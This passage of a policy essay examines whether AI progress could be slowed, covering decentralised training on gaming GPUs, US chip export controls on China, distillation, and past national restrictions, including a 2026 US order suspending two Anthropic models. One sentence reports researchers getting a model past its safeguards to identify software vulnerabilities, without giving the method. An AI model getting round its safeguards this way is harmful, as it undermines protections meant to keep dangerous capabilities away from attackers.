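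The simplest way to train a model across home computers, exchanging gradients after every step, is too slow for large models. Epoch AI gives the example of computers with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. Each exchange, at 32 bits per parameter in each direction, would take about eight days, so the run's 235,000 steps would take about 5,000 years.

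In 2023, Douillard and colleagues described DiLoCo, a training method in which computers exchange much less data. Each computer trains its own copy of the model alone for many steps. The computers then combine their changes and start again from the combined model. The DiLoCo team found that computers could work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in model quality. In the example, that cuts communication time from 5,000 years to ten.

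Engineers can then shrink each exchange. Rounding every number from 32 bits to four makes the exchange eight times smaller, which cuts ten years to 15 months. Sending only the most important quarter of the numbers cuts that to under four months. To limit the damage, each computer records what it left out and adds it to a later exchange. Computers can also send one part of the model while they continue training, so their chips spend less time waiting.

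In theory, these savings multiply, but developers haven't yet combined all of them in a run of that size. Training also becomes less efficient as more participants join. Going from one computer to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the pattern continues, a network of 10,000 computers would need six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model.

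DiLoCo has a more basic problem on gaming cards, because every participant must fit the whole model in memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 10-billion-parameter model needs 160 gigabytes, five times the memory of an RTX 5090.

The alternative is to split the model itself. Each computer holds a few layers, runs their calculations and passes the result to the next computer. Ryabinin and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that slow connections hold this method back less as models grow, because doubling the width of a layer doubles the data a computer has to send but quadruples the arithmetic it does in between. The company Pluralis Research compressed the data passed between computers by up to a factor of 100 and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It also trained a model with 7.5 billion parameters on a network of volunteers' computers. This method suits gaming cards best, since a card with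 little memory can hold a smaller piece of the model.

Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across separate computers. Much of the work is generating attempts at a problem, which is inference, and the computers can do this without exchanging anything until they finish. They can even use a version of the model that is a few steps out of date. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines to improve QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model small enough to run on an RTX 5090. The machines that generated attempts supplied four times as much compute as those that adjusted the parameters. However, Alibaba had already trained the starting model.

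### The largest runs so far

By the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs that trained a model from scratch had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI lists Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 (10 billion parameters), Pluralis's model (8 billion) and Nous Research's Consilience (40 billion). Training the largest frontier models, such as xAI's Grok 4, took about 1,000 times more compute.

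The memory figures suggest that the bigger runs used data-centre chips. INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo, so every participant needed about 160 gigabytes, which means at least two H100s or five RTX 5090s in one place. A full copy of Consilience would need 640 gigabytes, or eight H100s. A gaming PC with one card couldn't have met either requirement. It could take part only if the model were split up, as Pluralis does, and that approach has so far produced the smallest models of the group. These "decentralised" projects have mostly run across many small data centres rather than home PCs.

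The results were also modest. From the scores that Prime Intellect reported, Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would get about 98 on its capabilities index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A 1.5-billion-parameter Alibaba coding model trained with a similar amount of compute did about as well as INTELLECT-1. The slow connections therefore don't seem to have wasted much of the compute, which is mildly encouraging for decentralised training, but the total amount of compute was small.

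INTELLECT-1's training methods left much room for improvement. Its participants trained separately for about 38 minutes, then spent seven minutes exchanging updates. Epoch AI calculates that smaller exchanges would have allowed a model eight times larger, and that continuing to train during the exchanges would have doubled the size again. A model 16 times larger needs about 256 times the compute, or 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is close to what GPT-4 used. Epoch AI concludes that training at frontier scale over the internet is probably technically feasible.

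### Whether anyone could gather enough computers

Decentralised runs have grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up with frontier runs after five and a half years, in mid-2031.

Epoch AI doubts that the faster trend can last that long. The largest active network it found, Covenant AI's Templar, was training a 72-billion-parameter model at the end of 2025. Templar delivered 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, roughly the output of 8,600 RTX 5090s running at half their rated speed. A leading data centre delivered about 300 times more. To match that, a network would need nearly three million RTX 5090s, or half as many if they used eight-bit arithmetic.

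Epoch AI looked at two existing networks to judge how big a decentralised training network could get. Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate proteins, peaked at 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. Bitcoin is much bigger, with about $30 billion of equipment. The same money would buy a data centre that could do a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Bitcoin's machines can't train AI, so the comparison only shows how much investment a decentralised network can attract when it pays people to join.

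From these cases, Epoch AI estimates that decentralised runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that fast growth could continue for three to six years. These estimates don't fit together well, because runs growing 20-fold a year would be 50 times larger in 16 months and 5,000 times larger in less than three years. Unless a network attracts far more hardware than Bitcoin did, growth has to slow long before 2031. That supports Epoch AI's conclusion that decentralised projects are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade.

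A company that can afford frontier training also has little financial reason to spread it across the internet, because it gets more from the same chips in a data centre. Even Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, its larger successor to these projects, in one place.

Volunteers with enough gaming GPUs might be able to train a model that was near the frontier in 2025, even if they fell short of the current one. A training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a network the size of Folding@home would be worth about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data centre, because using 10,000 computers reduces its value by a factor of about six. Epoch AI estimates that training DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model from December 2025 that scored only slightly below o3, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

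Volunteers would need more than gaming GPUs to train a model like DeepSeek's. DeepSeek had skilled engineers, carefully prepared data and the results of many earlier experiments, and its model would have to be split into hundreds of pieces to fit on the volunteers' cards. Folding@home, a volunteer computing project, reached its peak during the COVID-19 pandemic, when people had an unusually good reason to donate computing time. A volunteer who only wants a good model at home can download one instead of helping to train it.

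## China's AI progress under US chip controls

China offers the closest thing to a natural experiment on how limited hardware affects a country's AI, although no country has had to do its AI research on gaming GPUs. The United States began restricting sales of the best data-centre chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese companies have since released models that trail the best American ones by months. The evidence is messy because the limits kept changing and Chinese companies always had far more computing power than home computers provide.

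### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first broad rule in October 2022. Companies needed a licence to sell China a chip that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of its links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 chips that had slower links but did AI arithmetic just as fast. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

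A year later BIS dropped the condition about links, which brought the H800 under the rule. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China, with much less arithmetic speed but plenty of memory. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 and reversed that decision in July. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter that ended in July, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

The US reversed other rules just as quickly. BIS set up a worldwide licensing system in January 2025 and announced in May that it would not enforce it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell approved Chinese customers the H200, which is faster than any chip it could legally sell in China before. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million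 H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028.

Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS moved to stop that on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips for any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China access to more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing power. They also need one to sell advanced chips to most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or stop serving them, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the research firm SemiAnalysis.

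### Gaming cards under the export rules

BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. An H100 scores about 15,800. The October 2023 rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres, unless they scored 4,800 or more. The RTX 4090, then the best gaming card on sale, scores about 5,300, so the rule covered it.

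Nvidia made slower versions for China. The scores below follow from its published speeds.

| Card | Launch | Score under the rule | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | October 2022 | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 4090 D (China) | January 2024 | 4,707 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 | January 2025 | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
| RTX 5090 D (China) | January 2025 | 4,750 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s |
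| RTX 5090 D V2 (China) | August 2025 | 4,750 | 24 GB | 1,344 GB/s |

All three cards made for the Chinese market score 1% to 2% below the US export limit. The 4090 D has only 11% less AI computing power than the ordinary 4090. The 5090 D has 29% less than the ordinary 5090, so a training job that takes a week on the ordinary card would take about ten days. But it has the same memory and bandwidth, so it can run finished models about as fast. Only the 5090 D V2 is noticeably slower at running them, by about a quarter.

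BIS could change what Chinese shops sold by publishing a performance limit, because one company designs these cards and it wanted to keep its Chinese customers. In that sense the control worked. But it covered only new exports, not the cards already in Chinese homes or what people did with them, and the replacement cards can do nearly everything a hobbyist could do with the originals. A government that wanted to keep AI research off gaming cards would have to set a much lower limit, which gamers would notice. Nobody seems to have measured whether the restriction slowed any research.

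### The gap in computing power

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has a big data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on four buildings and worked out how much heat these could remove, which gave a capacity of 286 megawatts for the computers inside. They then used Huawei's sales to estimate that the three buildings already running held about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older ones.

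A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, so the Horinger site has roughly 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Of the other Chinese sites that Cottier and Bye looked at closely, only two probably match it. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

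The gap in chip production is even wider. According to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), Huawei will produce about 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia, because it makes fewer chips and each one is slower. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these differences would limit Huawei to about 1% of Nvidia's total computing power.

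China is much less short of buildings and electricity than of chips. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the United States. That is over 40% of the American total, while China's share of the world's AI compute since 2022 is only about a seventh of the American share.

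### The gap between the models

On benchmarks, Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than these figures suggest. Epoch AI's index put the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, an average of four months behind in early 2026. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, puts the gap at "at least several months" and calls such estimates uncertain. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had predicted that China would probably match American models by the end of 2025, which was slightly too optimistic.

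Journalists expect the gap between American and Chinese AI to grow after the November 2026 restrictions. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, says China's lag could reach nine months. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, also expects the American lead to grow to nine months, from three to six before. It is too early to measure the change.

The longest estimate comes from Liang Wenfeng, the head and founder of DeepSeek. DeepSeek thinks it is 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies, according to leaked minutes of an investor meeting, which Zhang reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives the range as 6 to 18 months for Chinese AI as a whole. Liang was raising money to buy chips,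 so he had a reason to emphasise the effects of a chip shortage. But founders don't usually tell investors that they are further behind than their benchmark scores suggest.

We can check these numbers against a rough calculation. The minutes also put DeepSeek's computing power at around a twentieth of what the American leaders use. Suppose DeepSeek learned every new method as soon as they did. If the compute behind leading models grows 4.1 times a year and better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of three, effective compute grows about 12.3 times a year. The lag in years from having fewer chips is then:

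log(20) / log(12.3) = 1.2

That is about 14 months, within the range in Zhang's report. If methods improve tenfold a year instead, it is about ten months. The four-month lag on benchmarks is much shorter than both. Some of the difference may be because other Chinese companies have more chips than DeepSeek, and some because developers tune their models to the benchmarks. The rest would have to come from methods that Americans don't have or from copying American models.

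### What Chinese executives say limits them

Chinese executives have complained for years about access to chips. In July 2024, Liang said that DeepSeek's problem was bans on shipments of advanced chips, and had never been money. In May 2025, Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, called the shortage of graphics cards and computing resources the most severe problem. Allen quotes both remarks in *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

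According to the leaked minutes, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H100-generation chips, most of which had arrived in the previous two months. The minutes also put the largest American models at around 800 billion parameters used per token, and the most advanced Chinese ones at tens of billions. Liang said DeepSeek couldn't afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all its new funding on computing power.

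DeepSeek has not confirmed that the minutes are genuine. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that Bloomberg had not verified the transcript circulating online, and that DeepSeek suspended its next funding round partly because Liang was frustrated about the leak. His frustration is some evidence that the minutes were not entirely made up.

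According to the minutes, Liang attributed every difference between China and the United States to computing power. In the longer transcript, which The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026) translates in part, he gives another cause, which is that American companies started collecting high-quality labelled data earlier. He thought that catching up would take about a year, however much money or however many chips DeepSeek had. About half of its core researchers were working on this.

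Liang also said that free exploratory research "doesn't burn cards" and mainly needs ideas. This is the most direct support from China for the claim that people can discover better methods on very little hardware. But it is one remark in an investor meeting, and he gave no example of a method DeepSeek had found this way. His researchers can also test promising ideas on hardware equivalent to about 94,000 RTX 5090s, which someone with one gaming card can't do.

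Discussing the new restrictions in November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said companies now had fewer advanced chips for training, so Tencent's next model might take longer, according to Yicai's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026). But he thought Chinese chips were fully capable of running finished models. He may be right about each chip, but there may still be too few of them. The same month, DeepSeek limited its non-paying users to save computing power, according to Chinese reports cited in Lim's *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (2026).

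### Whether scarcity slowed China or made it efficient

Anthropic thinks the controls have been very successful. In its view, Chinese laboratories have talented researchers but not enough chips, and they have stayed close to their American rivals only by evading the controls and copying their models. It also argues that better methods can't replace compute, because finding them takes many experiments, which themselves need compute. Anthropic isn't neutral, since it competes with these companies and wants stricter controls. But DeepSeek and Tencent agree that Chinese laboratories don't have enough chips.

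Others emphasise what Chinese engineers learned from the shortage. Liang said that DeepSeek probably has a lasting advantage in cost, because American companies don't have to economise and so never learn how. DeepSeek invented multi-head latent attention, which saves memory. Moonshot, another Chinese company, built Kimi K3 as a mixture of experts that uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters per token.

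The best evidence about Chinese chips comes from LongCat 2.0, a model that the food-delivery company Meituan says it trained on more than 50,000 of them. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, checked whether this was plausible. The model uses about 48 billion parameters per token and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, which took about 10²⁵ FLOP. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, as Huawei has reported for another large run, they could have finished in about 33 days. Meituan also said that its chips had less memory than an H800 and that memory was the main bottleneck. It designed the model and the way it divided the work around that limit.

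Cunningham found the account technically sound, though nobody outside Meituan can confirm it. LongCat performs about as well as the cheaper American models, well below the frontier. Chinese chips also trail Nvidia's by much more in training than in inference. Nvidia's GB300 runs models about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, but trains them eight to ten times as fast. Cunningham estimates that a training run the size of Kimi K3's would take about 49 days on 50,000 of the Huawei chips and about five days on 50,000 GB300s.

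Software makes the difference worse. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years. DeepSeek is trying to switch to Chinese chips. According to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*, Liang told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority, and he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips as early as the end of 2026.

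I think these two views are more compatible than their supporters suggest. A chip shortage can make engineers use each chip better and still leave them behind where they would have been with more chips. The shortage explains why talented companies with plenty of electricity still trail, and the resulting efficiency explains why their models are so cheap to run. That efficiency doesn't give China much of a relative advantage, because DeepSeek publishes its methods and an American company with twenty times the chips can use them too.

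The second view matters more for a country that plans to slow its own AI development. If scarcity makes researchers look for ways to use less compute, a compute cap would encourage discoveries that make the cap less effective. Barnett also doubts that export controls alone would slow such discoveries much.

Whether the controls produced China's chip industry is less clear. Tencent's management expects the latest restrictions to speed up work on a domestic supply chain, according to Eastmoney's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Allen agrees that earlier controls increased China's desire for independence, but he points out that desire doesn't produce chips. China might well have built up its own chip industry without the controls. It came to dominate solar cells, where the United States had no export controls. The memory maker YMTC started a campaign to remove American suppliers in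 2019, before any significant controls applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on it full time.

### How many foreign chips China used

The comparison is harder because we don't know how much hardware the controls took away. In 2026, Chinese companies rented foreign computing power equal to about one million H100s, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report of figures from the *South China Morning Post*. That is more than the combined power of all the 910Cs, Huawei's main AI chip, sold by March 2026 (907,000 chips, equal to about 690,000 H100s). Before the November rule, the forecast in the same report was that the rented amount would reach the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s by the end of 2027.

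Smuggling adds to China's chip supply. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis says its data show more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips reaching China. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so this would be around a million H100s. In one case that Anthropic cites, US prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers.

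These amounts are large enough that China had something closer to partial access to chips at a higher price, so its record up to 2026 can't be used to judge what a strictly enforced limit would do.

Differences in spending also complicate the comparison. Allen expected five American companies to spend more than $450 billion on AI in 2026, an average of about $22 billion each per quarter. Tencent's capital spending rose more than sixfold in a year but was still only about $12 billion in the third quarter. Liang told investors that China puts less capital into AI, so Chinese companies would probably have had fewer chips than American ones even without controls.

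The rules of November 2026 should worsen the shortage, so Chinese progress in 2027 will be better evidence of the chip controls' effect than anything so far. SemiAnalysis already counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled. But American companies and the US government also began to restrict distillation more seriously at about the same time, as Parekh describes. If Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it.

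### How much China borrows from American models

Distillation lets a follower skip much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. The follower sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to imitate the replies. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of doing this through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It also cites a former ByteDance researcher who said Chinese companies use distillation to avoid building their own data pipelines. That would fit Liang's complaint about labelled data, since a strong model can supply answers that would otherwise have to come from expensive human experts.

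Chinese laboratories, like others, also learn from published research. For example, Moonshot took the Muon optimizer from the public NanoGPT speedrun. Researchers elsewhere learn from Chinese work too, and DeepSeek's publications are among the most useful in the field.

A released product can help competitors even if its developer doesn't explain how it works. In September 2024, OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first well-known model that reasoned at length before answering, but kept the method secret. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. DeepSeek's researchers had to work out their own method, but they knew from o1 that the approach was worth the effort. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories also use American models to speed up their own AI development.

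Nobody has measured how much each of these contributes. *America First*, a newsletter essay about whether the United States could slow AI by acting alone, proposes that someone measure this and describes its own argument as speculation without much empirical basis. Its evidence is mostly social media posts, including one researcher's rough estimate for Kimi K3. It also acknowledges that Chinese labs pioneered several techniques that American labs now use.

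### Whether a US slowdown would slow China

*America First* argues that if Chinese progress depends on American models, slowing those models would slow China too, and no treaty would be necessary. Copying American models would not by itself allow China to overtake them.

The delay this adds depends on how much of China's progress comes from copying American models. Suppose China is six months behind, the United States stops completely for two years, and export controls stay in place. China continues at its normal speed for the first six months, because it still has newer American models to copy, and draws level. After that, it loses whatever share of its progress came from copying.

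| Share of Chinese progress that needs new US models | Progress of the world's best model in two years | Delay to the world frontier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months' worth | 6 months |
| Half | 9 months' worth | 15 months |
| 80% | 3.6 months' worth | about 20 months |

If none of China's progress depends on American models, the delay equals the American lead, because China keeps its old speed. If half of it does, the delay is two and a half times as long. The table also shows that China's dependence doesn't make a short pause more effective, because a six-month pause would end just as China ran out of American models to copy.

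The main objection is that followers copy because it costs less than doing their own research, and would do more research if they had to. The fact that a company distils an American model doesn't prove that it needs to. DeepSeek has invented methods that others adopted, and Meituan has trained a large model on Chinese chips. The relevant measure is therefore how much slower China's progress would be once its companies had adjusted to working without copying. That slowdown is probably smaller than the share of China's progress that now comes from copying.

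However, original research takes more experiments than copying, and China is short of the chips to run them. In the AI Futures formula, research effort rises with experiment compute to the power of 0.4, so a laboratory with a twentieth of a rival's chips and equally good staff produces about 30% as much research effort. China's progress would therefore probably slow after it caught up, as long as the United States continued to withhold its chips. Much of this effect would disappear if the United States sold China the chips that American companies no longer wanted.

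I think some extra delay is likely, but a government shouldn't plan on any particular number of months. It also matters whether the United States slows development or only releases. *America First* suggests that American companies could release new capabilities more slowly while continuing to improve their models internally. This would protect the American lead and deny China new models to copy. But the world's most capable systems would keep advancing inside these companies, which is not what most advocates of a slowdown want.

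### The difference between being denied chips and giving them up

China's companies and government both want more AI, so when the United States restricts one source of chips, both look for another. A government that limited its own country's AI development would be working against its own companies, but it would have access to their buildings, accounts and electricity records. That access might make the limit much stricter than export controls have been, or the companies might persuade the government to abandon it.

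Throughout this period, China was also following a leader that kept releasing models and publishing results. Its record is therefore some evidence of how well a follower can do with fewer chips. If the leader stopped, its own researchers would have to make progress on restricted hardware without the help that Chinese laboratories had.

The controls also never stopped Chinese laboratories from doing research or adding chips. Most of DeepSeek's hardware in the leaked minutes was only two months old. A country that froze its stock of chips, or closed its data centres to experiments and left researchers with gaming GPUs, would impose a much harsher limit than any China has faced.

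## Measured effects of earlier national restrictions

Other countries imposed the chip controls on China. There is less evidence about countries that restrict a technology at home while others carry on with it. Economists have measured the effects of two such restrictions, and a third directly affected frontier AI in June 2026, but none of the three banned research.

| Restriction | In force | What the government limited | What remained legal |
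|---|---|---|---|
| US stem cell policy | August 2001 to March 2009 | Federal money for work on new embryonic cell lines | The same work with private or state money |
| Italy's block on ChatGPT | April 2023 | Use of one chatbot | Other AI tools, and AI research |
| US order to Anthropic | 12 to 30 June 2026 | Foreign nationals' access to two models | Training, experiments and all other models |

### Stem cells after 2001

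In 1998, James Thomson's laboratory at the University of Wisconsin isolated human embryonic stem cells, which can develop into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because the cells came from human embryos. Laboratories can share these cells as lines, which are stocks of cells that keep dividing. In August 2001, President George W. Bush decided that federal grants could pay for research on existing lines, but not for creating or studying new ones. Most of the existing lines were contaminated with mouse cells, so they were poorly suited to treatments. Scientists could still study new lines with other money if they kept that work physically separate from federally funded work.

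Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, estimated the policy's effect on American research. They counted the later papers that cited 16 early papers on human embryonic stem cells, separately for US and foreign authors. The American share might have fallen anyway as science grew in other countries, so they did the same for 51 early papers on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. The policy didn't apply to that field, which had also taken off in the United States in 1998 and spread abroad at a similar rate. The estimated effect is the fall in US stem cell papers relative to foreign ones, beyond any such change in RNA interference.

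US output was 51% below the expected level in 2001, 59% below it in 2002 and 2003, and 29% below it from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the difference was no longer statistically significant. If we count every year equally, American researchers lost nearly three years' worth of output in seven years. The loss was large even though the policy banned nothing and gave the field its first reliable federal funding.

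The policy can't explain much of the 2001 figure, because Bush announced it in August and a project takes at least six months to reach publication. Scientists had been unsure about funding since the election, and the new administration had put existing grant applications on hold. Furman and colleagues accept that they can't fully separate the effects of this uncertainty and the rules.

The later figures also depend on the comparison group. When the three economists compared the field with research on adult and animal stem cells instead, only the fall in 2002 and 2003 was significant. They distrust this comparison because researchers could easily switch between kinds of stem cell. But switching would make the gap look larger, so the weaker result is a reason to be careful about the years after 2003.

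### How American stem cell research recovered

The 25 top-ranked US universities lost about 33% of their expected output on average and recovered almost completely after 2003. Other American institutions lost 46% and were still behind at the end of the period. The top universities could raise private money. Harvard, for example, founded a stem cell institute in 2004 and had about $50 million from donors by 2006. State governments were slower. New Jersey was the first to award research grants, in December 2005.

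Foreign partners may also have helped. Papers with both US and foreign authors became rarer in 2001, but the policy had no measurable effect on them after that. The number of papers with only American authors fell much further. Furman and colleagues think that American scientists, possibly those at poorer institutions, worked with people in countries where materials were easier to get. This is plausible but unproven, because co-authorship doesn't show who did which experiment.

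Britain, Israel and several Asian countries increased their commitment to stem cell research in these years. Even so, the number of foreign stem cell papers grew only about as fast as the number of foreign papers on RNA interference, so foreign laboratories don't seem to have made up for the missing American work. The field probably lost some progress before the recovery.

An AI researcher under a compute restriction would have the same reason to look for a partner abroad, and the partnership would be easier to arrange because she could write the code at home and a co-author could run it in a foreign data centre. Private money would help her less than it helped Harvard, because a compute cap applies whoever pays for the chips. She could buy a gaming GPU, but it can't do the work of a data centre, whereas a privately funded stem cell laboratory can do the same experiments as a federally funded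 one.

A government that only withdrew its own research grants would barely affect frontier AI, since companies pay for most of it. AI research also may not recover at the same speed as American stem cell research, which took about six years to return to its expected level. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder is mid-2028, so even two or three years of slower research could cover the whole period that matters to him.

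### Italy without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting the personal data it used to train the system. The block ended in late April, after OpenAI responded to the authority's concerns.

David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, economists at Monash University in Australia, used Italy's block of ChatGPT to measure how useful the chatbot was to programmers. They tracked activity on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and every public action has a time stamp. Programmers in nearby countries still had ChatGPT, so a change that appeared only in Italy was probably due to the block.

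Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, reported that Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after Italy blocked ChatGPT and recovered in the next three. They measured output by releases on GitHub, which are finished versions of a program that other people can download. Only 2.4% of the users in the main sample made a release on a given day, and the block reduced this by 1.2 percentage points. The fall appeared only among users who listed an employer or other organisation, and their total activity on the site didn't change significantly.

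Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced this draft with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). It covered more than 36,000 users instead of about 8,000, added Spain to the comparison group of Austria and France, and compared four working days before the block with four after it. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. About 23% of users did some productive work on a given day, and a fall of more than about 4% in that share is unlikely, given the margin of error.

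The larger study did find effects on some groups and tasks. Italians became about a third less likely to close an "issue" (a reported bug or request), though few people did this on any given day. Less experienced programmers became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of their changes. One possible reason is that beginners had been losing more time to ChatGPT's mistakes than its help saved. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions were wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They also think the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

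The better data show no general fall, and the beginners' gain peaked after two days and then shrank. The early finding of a 50% fall followed by a quick recovery therefore shouldn't guide policy.

Italians also had plenty of substitutes. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology, still worked, as did the chatbots Claude and Bard. Interest in ways to bypass the block jumped within days. A slowdown that closed one AI service but left others open would probably achieve just as little, and people running an open-weight model on a gaming GPU wouldn't need a substitute.

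The small effect is a poor guide to what would happen now. ChatGPT was then four months old and often wrong. OpenAI's agents now complete many of the research tasks its staff give them, and a laboratory that lost all such help would probably slow down noticeably.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US Commerce Department sent the company a letter requiring a licence to export the models or transfer them within the country, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

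According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone but kept its older models available.

Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried to persuade Anthropic to hold back the release, and that the models should stay locked, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government's own systems were better protected.

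The US government used a type of letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. It had used such letters before to block chip sales to China, but Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States has enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model. The letter arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic announced the shutdown late that night. Anthropic could shut down both models that quickly because, unlike a downloaded open-weight model, they ran on servers that it and its cloud partners controlled.

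### Whether research continued, and what rivals released

The order put no limit on training or experiments. It came closest to restricting research by barring the company's foreign staff from its best models. That ended after two weeks, when a second letter on 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for those employees and a list of trusted organisations, as Tech Policy Press reported. In the meantime, the staff could use Claude Opus 4.8. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index, a test made up of projects like those that remote workers do for pay, and Opus 4.8 completed about half as many.

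Anthropic clearly kept working during the suspension. It trained a new classifier (a small AI system that screens requests) to block the technique Amazon had found. It also released the model Claude Sonnet 5 on the day the controls ended, according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). Sonnet 5 must have been nearly finished when the order came, so its release is weak evidence of how fast research was going. Nobody seems to have measured that speed, and an interruption this short would be hard to detect in later models.

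American rivals gained less than they might have. OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June (*Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, 2026), but at the government's request it initially gave access only to a small group of partners. Google postponed the promised June release of Gemini 3.5 Pro to July. A government can hold back all the companies in its own country, so a domestic competitor doesn't necessarily benefit when one of them has to stop.

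The order had no such power over Chinese companies. Moonshot and Zhipu both released open-weight coding models that week, though they must have planned the releases earlier. DeepSeek's V4 already cost $3.48 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). But V4 was only about as good as American models from February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind. Anthropic's models were unavailable for 19 days. Even if all American research had stopped for that long, the American lead would have shrunk by a tenth to a fifth.

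### Why some restrictions end quickly and others last

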